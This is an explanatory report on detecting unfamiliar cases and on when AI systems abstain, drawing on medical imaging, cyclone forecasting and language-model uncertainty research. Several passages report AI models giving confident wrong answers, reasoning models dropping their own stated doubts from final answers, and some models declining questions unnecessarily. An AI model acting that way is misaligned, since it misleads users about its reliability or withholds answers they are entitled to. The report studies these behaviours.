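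Autoencoders, which compress an image and then try to rebuild it, work on a similar principle, because they tend to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection* reports a near-miss test on lymph node slides, in which cancer that had spread from elsewhere was the familiar disease and a lymphoma was the unfamiliar one. Two detectors based on autoencoders separated them almost perfectly, while some models that relied on the entropy of their predictions had an AUROC of only about 60%. The slides came from two collections, so the autoencoders may have partly detected differences in how laboratories prepared them.

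Finally, designers can train a model on example outliers, either by teaching it to give low-confidence predictions for them or by adding an "anything else" label. Li and colleagues tried the extra label on a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the example outliers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Training a different network to give low-confidence predictions for outliers improved detection on most of their tests, but cut accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar things.

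Training can also pull familiar cases closer together in the network's features, so that unfamiliar ones are easier to detect. *PolypSAM-Open* did this for a program that outlines growths in the bowel. On 590 images of surgical instruments it had never seen, its distance score had an AUROC of 95%. A version with standard training scored 43%, worse than guessing. Surgical instruments look very different from growths, though, so this result is weak evidence that the method would recognise rare diseases.

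### Does abstention need to detect novelty?

One reply to Li and colleagues is that a system should abstain when it is likely to be wrong, whether or not the case is new. If a new camera makes moles look slightly different but the program still recognises them, flagging them all would mean abstaining too often. Li and colleagues agree that in such cases it is often better to make the model cope with the change than to detect it. But this reply doesn't help with a disease the program has no label for, because if the program doesn't notice that the case is new, its answer will be wrong.

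Another reply is that larger models trained on more varied images learn more of the features a detector needs. Li and colleagues found that they do, but slowly. The largest model they tried was trained on images from across the internet, but in one hard test, any detector using its features would still have had an error of more than 5%.

Disagreement within an ensemble is not a reliable sign of novelty either. Li and colleagues point out that it shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar cases remain just as unfamiliar. Disagreement can still be informative. In the engineering tests from the last section, Lawal and colleagues found that ensembles ranked their errors correctly on unprecedented cases but underestimated their size.

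### Limits in principle

Hein et al. (2019) showed in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* that a very common type of network can be almost certain about inputs unlike any it was trained on. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, each unit eventually either always passes its number on or always gives zero. The raw scores for the labels then change at a constant rate, and the gap between the top two nearly always grows. With two labels, softmax turns a gap of 1 into a probability of 73% and a gap of 10 into 99.995%. A program that reads blood tests could therefore be almost certain of its diagnosis because someone entered a value in the wrong units.

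Overconfidence on inputs far from the training data is the easier flaw to manage. A simple range check would catch a value recorded in the wrong units, and the pixel values in an image have a fixed range. Hein et al. also found a way to train networks to be less confident far from their training data, with about the same accuracy on ordinary images. Near misses are a different problem because they lie close to the training data.

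*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that when familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap, no method can learn from familiar examples alone to detect every kind of unfamiliar case. Learning here means that the method's error approaches the lowest achievable error as examples accumulate, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar cases look like.

Suppose that 1% of moles and 40% of tumours of a type missing from the training pictures appear as a smooth dark spot. If one patient in 1,000 has the tumour, 96% of smooth dark spots are moles and the program should accept them. If one patient in three has it, 95% are tumours and the program should flag them. The training pictures of moles are the same in both situations, so the program can't learn from them which rule to use.

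Removing the overlap isn't enough, because unfamiliar cases could still fall in any of the gaps between training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm this but show that detection is possible if every unfamiliar case is more than some known distance from every possible familiar one. A detector can then accept any case within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the gaps. They prove a similar result for cases whose probabilities vary smoothly, and suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have properties like these.

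Rare diseases fit those assumptions badly. When a tumour looks much like a mole, the gap between them is small, and someone has to know its size. If the gap is small and the detector has only 12 training images of a tumour, most later patients' images of the same tumour would probably differ too much from all 12, and the detector would flag them as unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

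### Harder tests on medical images

Recent tests show that a detector can catch some kinds of unfamiliar cases much better than others. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) tested versions of a detector set to accept 95% of familiar slides. The best version wrongly accepted about 0.1% of slides with a very different stain and 4% to 5% of slides of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. But it also accepted 34% of melanomas and 38% of cancers of the womb lining. The paper classes all these cancers as "far" from the familiar slides, so a closely related disease could be even harder to detect.

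A case that looks more unusual isn't always easier to detect. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, using pictures without ink on the skin. They then tested detectors on pictures with ink markings. One distance score, the Mahalanobis distance, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which doesn't.

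Anthony and colleagues tried 40 detectors on seven sets of tests, and most did worse when the unfamiliar object differed in colour from what the network had learned to look at. They digitally recoloured some of the objects to help rule out other differences between the pictures as the cause. They suggest this happens because colour already varies a lot in the network's features, and distance scores often discount the kinds of variation that are common in training. Reducing the influence of those features helped several detectors. A hospital that tests its detector only with red ink could therefore badly misjudge how it handles black ink, and the test would be an even weaker guide to how it handles a new disease.

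Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets and found that choosing the ones that did best on everyday photographs would probably give poor results on medical images. They also describe an earlier competition on brain and abdominal scans, in which no detector was robust enough for immediate use in clinics. Much less is known about other kinds of medical data. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, which deals with chemical marks on DNA, notes that researchers have developed and tested most detectors on images.

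### What missed cases do to the error rate

Suppose a program accepts 95% of familiar cases and gets 2% of those wrong. Its detector lets through 30% of unfamiliar cases, and the program gets half of those wrong. Some of its answers are right because the unfamiliar cases include odd pictures of diseases it knows. If a share u of all cases is unfamiliar, its selective error is

[0.95 × 0.02 × (1 − u) + 0.30 × 0.50 × u] / [0.95 × (1 − u) + 0.30 × u].

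Here are the results for 10,000 cases.

| | 1% unfamiliar | 20% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases answered | 9,405 | 7,600 |
| Wrong answers among them | 188 | 152 |
| Unfamiliar cases answered | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong answers among them | 15 | 300 |
| Selective error | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Share of flagged cases that are unfamiliar | 12% | 78% |

When unfamiliar cases are rare, a mediocre detector barely affects the average error rate. A hospital that checks 1,000 of the program's answers will find only about three for unfamiliar cases, too few to show that the program gets half of such cases wrong. If unfamiliar cases then rise to 20% of all cases, the selective error (the error rate among cases the program answers) more than doubles, and unfamiliar cases account for two-thirds of all mistakes, though neither the program nor the detector has changed.

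This example's assumption that the detector lets through 30% of unfamiliar cases is fairly optimistic. The average in Li and colleagues' tests was about 60%. At 60%, the selective error would be 2.3% if 1% of cases were unfamiliar and 8.5% if 20% were. If the detector let through 30% but all the unfamiliar patients had diseases outside the program's labels, all the program's answers for them would be wrong, and the selective error would be 2.3% with 1% unfamiliar cases and 9.2% with 20%.

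False alarms are a problem too. When 1% of cases are unfamiliar, 495 of the 565 cases the detector flags are familiar. A stricter threshold would catch more unfamiliar cases but also send doctors more familiar ones.

### Forecasting storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test than medicine because researchers can remove one kind of event from the historical record, train a model on the rest, and then test it on that kind of event. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the record.

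Sun and colleagues trained three versions of a model on weather data from 1979 to 2015. The first used all the data. For the second, they removed every sample in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For the third, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They then tested all three versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

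One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023. The two versions trained on strong storms forecast the strengthening about a day late, but nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5 (a pressure below 970 hPa in these data). The version trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on it would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm. Across all 20 storms, this version forecast weakening when a storm was already stronger than any in its training data.

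Sun and colleagues write that the model gave "no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". For Lee, they ran 255 forecasts, using five separately trained networks and 51 slightly different starting conditions. Every one showed the storm weakening at first, so disagreement between the networks would not have revealed the mistake. The model also forecast global weather, weaker storms and the paths of the strong ones about as well as the full version. Near the storm's centre, the winds and pressures in both versions' forecasts broke a basic law of cyclone physics, so checking for this would not have singled out the bad forecasts.

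FourCastNet has no way to abstain, and Sun and colleagues did not add a detector for unfamiliar cases. A well-designed one might have caught some of these failures. A check for unusually low pressure anywhere in the world would have missed the storms, because the training data still contained many equally low readings from storms outside the tropics. A check limited to the tropics would have worked only after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, which is late for a warning.

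The model did better when it had seen similar storms elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only the North Atlantic or only the Western Pacific from the training data, the model forecast that all the tested storms in that region would strengthen, and many of its forecasts reached Category 5. Low-pressure storms outside the tropics had not helped in this way, probably because different physical processes drive them.

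Newer AI models have forecast the paths of real cyclones well. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues compared FGN, a Google DeepMind forecasting model, with the leading European physics-based system. FGN predicted location more accurately for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, and the spread of its forecasts did not reliably match the size of its errors.

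These results are compatible with Sun and colleagues' experiment. Today's models train on decades of data that include many strong storms, and a cyclone's path depends mostly on common large-scale winds. Good forecasts in one season are therefore little evidence of how well a model would forecast a storm stronger than any on record. Chalumeau and colleagues cite earlier evaluations that found substantial shortcomings in AI forecasts of record-breaking weather. Sun and colleagues tested only one model, now an old one, and one kind of event, so newer models may extrapolate better. But past scores alone would not show whether they do, because the version of FourCastNet that missed every Category 5 storm had scored as well as the full version on ordinary weather.

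## Do language models carry a usable signal of what they do not know?

The weather model in the last section gave no sign that its forecasts for the strongest storms were wrong. Language models offer more possible signs of error. Even when a wrong answer sounds confident, the probabilities the model assigned to its words, its answers on other attempts or its internal activity may differ from those seen with a right answer. Any of these could serve as a confidence score if it separates right answers from wrong ones well enough.

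### Why models have gaps

A model can work out the plural of a new word from similar words, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues mentioned in the first section sets a lower limit on the resulting errors in a pretrained model (one that has had only its initial training). If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong.

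The proof uses Good–Turing estimation, which estimates how much a sample has missed. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the person's birthday appears nowhere in the other 999. A new mention should be much like the one we removed, so there is also about a 20% chance that the next birthday the model is asked for is missing from its training text. The model can then only guess, and with 365 possible dates, nearly every guess will be wrong.

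If s is the share of facts seen once and E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, the error rate is at least

s − 2/E − δ,

minus a further term that shrinks as the training text grows. For birthdays, E is 364, so 2/E is only about half a percentage point. Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can achieve an error rate of about s, so the limit can't be much higher.

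The result doesn't force a model that can abstain to make errors, because the lower bound on errors depends on δ. This term measures how far the model's pattern of answering departs from that of its training text. Pretraining keeps δ small by teaching the model to imitate that text, so if the text usually gives a birthday, the model will too. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and its δ is close to 1, so the lower bound falls to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a form of calibration, but it differs from having confidence that matches accuracy. A model can abstain on every birthday it hasn't seen and still be right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

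Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the theorem on very simple language models that predict each word from the one before, trained on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. False statements increased by less than the share of facts seen once, but miscalibration, which the theorem subtracts, also rose. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes the model depart from the true frequencies, cut false statements by up to 40%.

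Many facts about rare diseases are probably of this kind, since a single case report may be the only source. The theorem doesn't cover every error. Kalai and colleagues note that models often invent references to publications, even though other texts mention most publications many times. The theorem also doesn't show whether a model can distinguish the facts it has learned from those it has to guess.

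### The probabilities behind an answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter the model picks can serve as a confidence score, like an image classifier's highest class probability. For longer answers, a program can add up the logarithms of the token probabilities, or average them so that an answer doesn't score badly just for being long.

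Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared this signal with the confidence that models state. They gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and asked for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Every model's typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, whether or not the answer was right. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 51% to 70%, where AUROC here means the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. The probability of the chosen letter had an AUROC of 71% to 87% and beat stated confidence in every model.

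The best model, GPT-4o, got 89% of the questions right. It got 98% right when its token probability was above the best threshold and 66% right when it was below. Based on the published rates, about 72% of its answers were above the threshold, so abstaining on the other 28% would have cut the error rate among the questions it answered from 11% to 2%. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the threshold on the same questions, so the result is slightly optimistic. The threshold also rounds to 100%, so these probabilities are better for ranking answers than for estimating how often they are right. The study used models available in 2024 and left out Claude and Gemini because they didn't provide token probabilities.

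A second signal is the probability a model assigns to the token "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true or false. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, traces this method to Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. It requires a second run of the model, so it is worthwhile only if it ranks answers better than the token probabilities already available from the first.

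### Asking the same question again

A model that has to guess may give a different answer when asked again. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table gives the results when the models received no instructions about scoring. The percentages come from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or two.

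| Model | Answer rate | Selective error | Answer rate with the check | Selective error with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models, but only about a third of those from Claude, which declined a third of the questions even without the check. It also removed some of each model's right answers.

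Semantic entropy extends this to more answers and measures how widely their meanings vary. As described in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026), the method samples several answers and groups any two that imply each other, so "50 mg" and "fifty milligrams" count as one answer. It then calculates the entropy of the groups.

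Suppose a model answers ten times when asked which drug to try first for the rare tumour. Four answers name one drug, three name a second, two a third and one a fourth. The entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28 nats,

where nats are the units that go with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score 2.30, the maximum. If all ten answers name the same wrong drug, there is only one group, and the entropy is zero. Ten identical right answers also score zero, so no threshold on semantic entropy can separate the two cases.

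Errors like this may matter more as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, while errors that a model repeats every time stay about as common or become more common. Repeated errors therefore make up a growing share of the total. All four types of detector in the study struggled with them. But different models often repeat different errors, and adding evidence from a second model's internal activity improved detection considerably.

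Manchingal and colleagues get some of this variety from a single model by training several small add-ons, each with different settings. The system gives a single answer only if the lowest probability any add-on assigns to it is higher than the highest probability any add-on assigns to any other answer. For example, if one answer gets between 50% and 70% and its nearest rival between 10% and 45%, the system gives the first. If the rival's range reaches 55%, it returns both. At the same answer rate, this was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than semantic entropy on questions about a supplied passage. When the context of multiple-choice questions was corrupted, the system rightly gave a single answer less often, but it still did so for 65% to 71% of them, down from around 90%.

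### Probes on internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A probe can detect a signal that never affects what the model writes, but it needs access to the model's internals and must be trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

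Detecting wrong answers from a model's hidden states may not require many labels. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 questions to calculate the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers. New answers scored higher the further their hidden states lay in that direction. In three small models, using 100 questions was no better than using 50. The method had an AUROC of 69%, compared with 58% for token probabilities. At least one index lists the paper as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the team may have changed its mind about how much the method adds.

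Other recent results suggest that probing a model's hidden states adds little over strong baselines. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a strong set of signals from the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUROC by 3 percentage points for a Qwen model and 6 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the output signals alone were nearly perfect, the gain was less than half a point. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions based only on features of the question, such as its subject and type. The probe was about 2 points more accurate overall but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions, and both differences were small enough to be noise.

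That paper also gives a reason to expect this. The model itself makes the decision to answer or decline, so something inside it must represent that decision, but it need not represent whether an answer is correct, because that depends on facts outside the model.

### Recalling something is not the same as being right

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that a model's hidden states mostly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject of a statement. They asked two open models to complete 12,293 factual statements and divided the errors into two kinds. A model asked where an unknown person was born may name a city unrelated to them, whereas it may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text often mentions the two together. To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the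 person's name and measured how much the prediction changed.

For Llama-3-8B, probes and simpler signals separated the first kind of error from right answers with an AUROC of 86% to 93%. For errors based on a false association, the range was 48% to 69%, and token probability scored 49%, no better than chance. The model produces the wrong answer "Chicago" through much the same internal process as a right answer, so a detector has little to distinguish them by.

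This is partly good news for sparse data. On the least-known subjects, Llama got only 5% of statements right, but nearly all its errors were of the kind that detectors catch. On the best-known subjects, it got 52% right, and almost three in ten of its errors came from false associations. But many rare diseases are related to well-known ones. A question about an unusual variant of melanoma could lead the model to recall facts about ordinary melanoma, and a detector would then classify the answer as something the model had learned.

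In 2025, Anthropic researchers described on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread a mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether it declines to answer. It involves features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features pushes the model to say that it can't answer, and is active by default whenever a user asks something. When the model recognises a name, features for known people and topics suppress this group. The model says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

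To check this, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can misfire because it responds to a familiar name, even when the question is about something else. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Although the model couldn't name a paper of his, some of the "known" features were weakly active, enough to hold back the default refusal. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model eventually declined. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention.

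These studies examine a few questions in detail on one small, now old model. The interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, and switching on the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, but that part fits the results of Cheang and colleagues, who used different models and methods.

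### Unsolvable problems that models answer anyway

Models sometimes carry the right signal but don't act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, on mathematics problems made unsolvable by a flaw such as a missing fact or an undefined operation. The models were told to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they did so for only 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise, they made up what was missing, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of space.

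The models' internal activity was more informative than their answers. Liu and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most could tell the two apart more than 80% of the time. The researchers also interrupted models that kept repeating their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of these cases, the model correctly abstained at least once. Many could also explain the flaw in the problem, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had told them there was one.

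Liu and colleagues then nudged a model towards abstaining when its hidden states suggested that it had detected the flaw. The models now abstained on 61% to 78% of unsolvable problems, while the change in accuracy on solvable ones ranged from −2.5 to +0.7 percentage points. The hidden states therefore contained information about the flaw that the models weren't using.

The result may not extend to gaps in a model's knowledge. A model can spot that a problem leaves out a number by reading it carefully, but the wording of a question about a rare tumour doesn't show whether the model ever learned the answer. The unsolvable problems used to train and test the probes also came from the same editing process, so the probes may have partly learned to recognise traces of the editing.

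### Do the signals carry over to new questions?

A hospital with 12 cases of a rare tumour has too few to train a probe or set a reliable threshold. It would have to use other questions for both and hope that the signal still works for this tumour.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives strong reasons to doubt that language models carry a usable signal of what they do not know. A leading detector had an AUROC of 73% on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models were supposed to base on supplied material. A rule that flagged every answer to one type of task, writing text from structured data, scored 71%, because models make more errors on that task. Detectors can therefore do well by recognising the type of task. When the researchers moved detectors to a different collection of questions,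 all of them did little better than chance.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a much better result with probes trained on the same collection. These probes read the hidden states of a separate "observer" model as it processes the answer, so they don't need access to the model that wrote it. They still performed well on a new set of questions. They test only whether a supplied text supports an answer, and only in English. The paper makes no claim about medicine.

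The table compares the AUROC of several signals on the original and new questions. The bottom three rows involve no training on the original questions, so they show whether a signal works equally well on different kinds of question.

| Signal | Original questions | AUROC | New questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Llama-2-7B (Dubanowska and colleagues) | RAGTruth | 80% | Questions about other passages | 51% |
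| Probes on observer models (*Grounding Probes*) | RAGTruth | about 89% | Questions from another collection | 84–94% |
| Token probability, Phi-3-Mini (Bentegeac and colleagues) | US medical exam | 71% | Mainland Chinese medical exam | 56% |
| Token probability, Llama-3.1-8B (Bentegeac and colleagues) | US medical exam | 73% | Mainland Chinese medical exam | 59% |
| Self-evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B (Phalod) | School science | 89% | Common misconceptions | 67% |

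Bentegeac and colleagues report the drop on Chinese questions only for smaller models. On French, Indian and Taiwanese exams, token probability still beat stated confidence. Token probability generally worked better in models that got more questions right, so it is weakest where a model knows least.

Self-evaluation gave the most uneven results. On school science, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC from 56%, using average token probability, to 89%. On questions built around common misconceptions, it raised the same model's AUROC only from 59% to 67%. It lowered the AUROC of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a model trained to reason, from 61% to 49%. TinyLlama's fell from 56% to 36%, which means its wrong answers tended to get higher confidence scores than its right ones. One plausible explanation is that self-evaluation can catch errors in reasoning but not misconceptions the model has learned. Phalod also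 found that adding up the token log-probabilities was often the better choice in practice.

Probes seem to work better with new wording than with new kinds of question. *HACK* (2025) found that changing the style of prompt reduced probes' performance by less than 5%. Armstrong and colleagues found that the direction they calculated from school science questions also worked on similar subjects, where choosing the highest-scoring answer was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using token probabilities. That direction failed on the misconception questions. In two of the three models they compared, the directions for the two types of question were almost at right angles, so a high score on one was almost no help in predicting the score on the other. With 50 labelled misconception questions, the method worked well on those too, so a small local sample can help if someone can label it.

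A second model can also act as the checker. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend its answers to graduate-level science questions while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged individual steps. Haiku accepted 77% of Sonnet's original answers, and 84% of those were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version accepted only 43% of answers, but 98% of those were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many academic fields, the gap in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers disappeared or reversed for weaker pairs. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to checkers that lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. Where the gap reversed, abstaining whenever the checker objected would have withheld the more accurate answers.

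## Do language models say so when they do not know?

Token probabilities and probes can show that an answer is unreliable, but most users see only what the model writes. To abstain when it does not know the answer, a model must become less confident, its confidence must fall below the threshold for answering, and it must then decline to answer. For example, a model that is 99% confident when it knows the answer and 92% confident when it is guessing would still answer every question if the threshold were 90%. A model that puts its confidence at 40%, well below that threshold, may still offer a diagnosis.

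### Facts that current models have not learned

The most recent broad evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that the AI evaluation company revised in October 2026. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short answer, such as the number of arteries that enter the lesser pelvis in adult men. The models have no search tools, and the researchers tell them it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. Another model grades each response as right, wrong, partly right or not attempted.

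The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the scoring rule from the first section with L = 1, where an error loses as much as a right answer earns. The hallucination rate describes only the questions that a model did not get right:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test, with 79% of its answers right and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% were wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining 21% of questions that it answered wrongly, is therefore about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. Even the model with the most correct answers gave a wrong answer more than half the time when it didn't have the right one.

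Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero, and the next lowest rate (8%) belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, in September 2026 results on the original questions, Argon had a lower hallucination rate than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (15% compared with 51%) but also got fewer questions right (50% compared with 63%).

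The table adds some models from 2025. The shares of wrong answers and the selective error are calculated from the published figures, with partly right answers counted as abstentions.

| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Selective error | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 46% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% | −10 |
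| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% | 43% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 23% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Original | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% | 13% | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Revised | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% | 67 |

Compared with Astra, Argon gave 13 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 11 fewer wrong ones. At L = 1 these differences nearly cancel out, so the net scores are almost equal. At L = 3, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6, so a hospital should prefer Argon even though it gives fewer right answers. These totals don't show how many of the answers Argon withheld would have been right. Argon gave 5 fewer right answers per 100 than Google's previous large model, which suggests that some of its abstentions were unnecessary, but the two models also differ in other ways.

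At L = 9, the limit for selective error is 10%, and every model in the table exceeds it. On the revised questions, Argon's rate of 4% would meet the limit if the model got more than about 30% of them right, which seems likely because it got 50% right on the original set. The questions are also harder than most that users ask, because Jackson and colleagues selected them to challenge the best models of 2025. They told the models that a wrong answer was worse than no answer, but not how much worse.

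When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a positive net score, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead with a score of 13. It led because of how much it knew. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, it got 54% right but had a hallucination rate of 88%, so it hardly ever declined.

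Much of the progress since then has also come from models knowing more. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.2, the share of wrong answers fell from 31% to 12%, but the hallucination rate did not fall (49% and 57%). The comparison is rough because the revised test leaves out questions that had become too easy. Still, Fable seems to make fewer errors mainly because it knows more facts. Knowing more helps least with a rare disease, where there may be little more text to learn from. Argon shows that a model can also make fewer errors by declining to answer more often.

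To judge how far to trust an answer, a user needs to know the model's selective error, which is the share of the answers it gives that are wrong. The hallucination rate can mislead here. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates in 2025 because it declined or hedged on most questions, but 58% of the answers it did give were wrong. Its selective error was slightly worse than that of GPT-5, whose hallucination rate was three times as high.

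Memorised answers probably don't explain the scores. Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions, and across 86 models, net scores on the public questions differed from those on the private ones by an average of only 0.2 points. A bigger limitation is that the original questions are all in English, and many come from American and British sources.

### Questions that cannot be answered as asked

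AA-Omniscience covers only facts that a model could have learned. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, now well out of date, on AbstentionBench, which covers more reasons to abstain. It mixes answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones from 20 datasets. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some are matters of opinion. Others leave out a necessary fact or don't make clear what the user wants.

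The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100% on a set of well-known mysteries to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Llama models of very different sizes (8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters) abstained about equally often. Models that were better at school mathematics were also better at identifying problems that lacked information, but on questions about recent events, the more accurate models abstained less.

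Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through its later training. Developers first trained it to imitate good responses, then to produce responses that people prefer, and finally to solve problems with checkable answers. The first two stages made it abstain more in most situations. But when a question lacked a necessary fact, imitation training made it abstain much less, perhaps because the examples included few such questions. The final stage also reduced abstention.

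That result led them to test two reasoning models, each against the ordinary model it came from. The reasoning models were on average 24% worse at abstaining, even in mathematics and science. When one of them reasoned for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but did not get better at declining unanswerable ones, and on one dataset it got worse. The models' written reasoning often contained doubts, but they answered anyway and left the doubts out of the final answer. Liu and colleagues found much the same in the newer reasoning models described in the last section.

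Both kinds of model abstained more when a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's question, described the situations that call for abstention. Unnecessary abstention increased little. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying problem.

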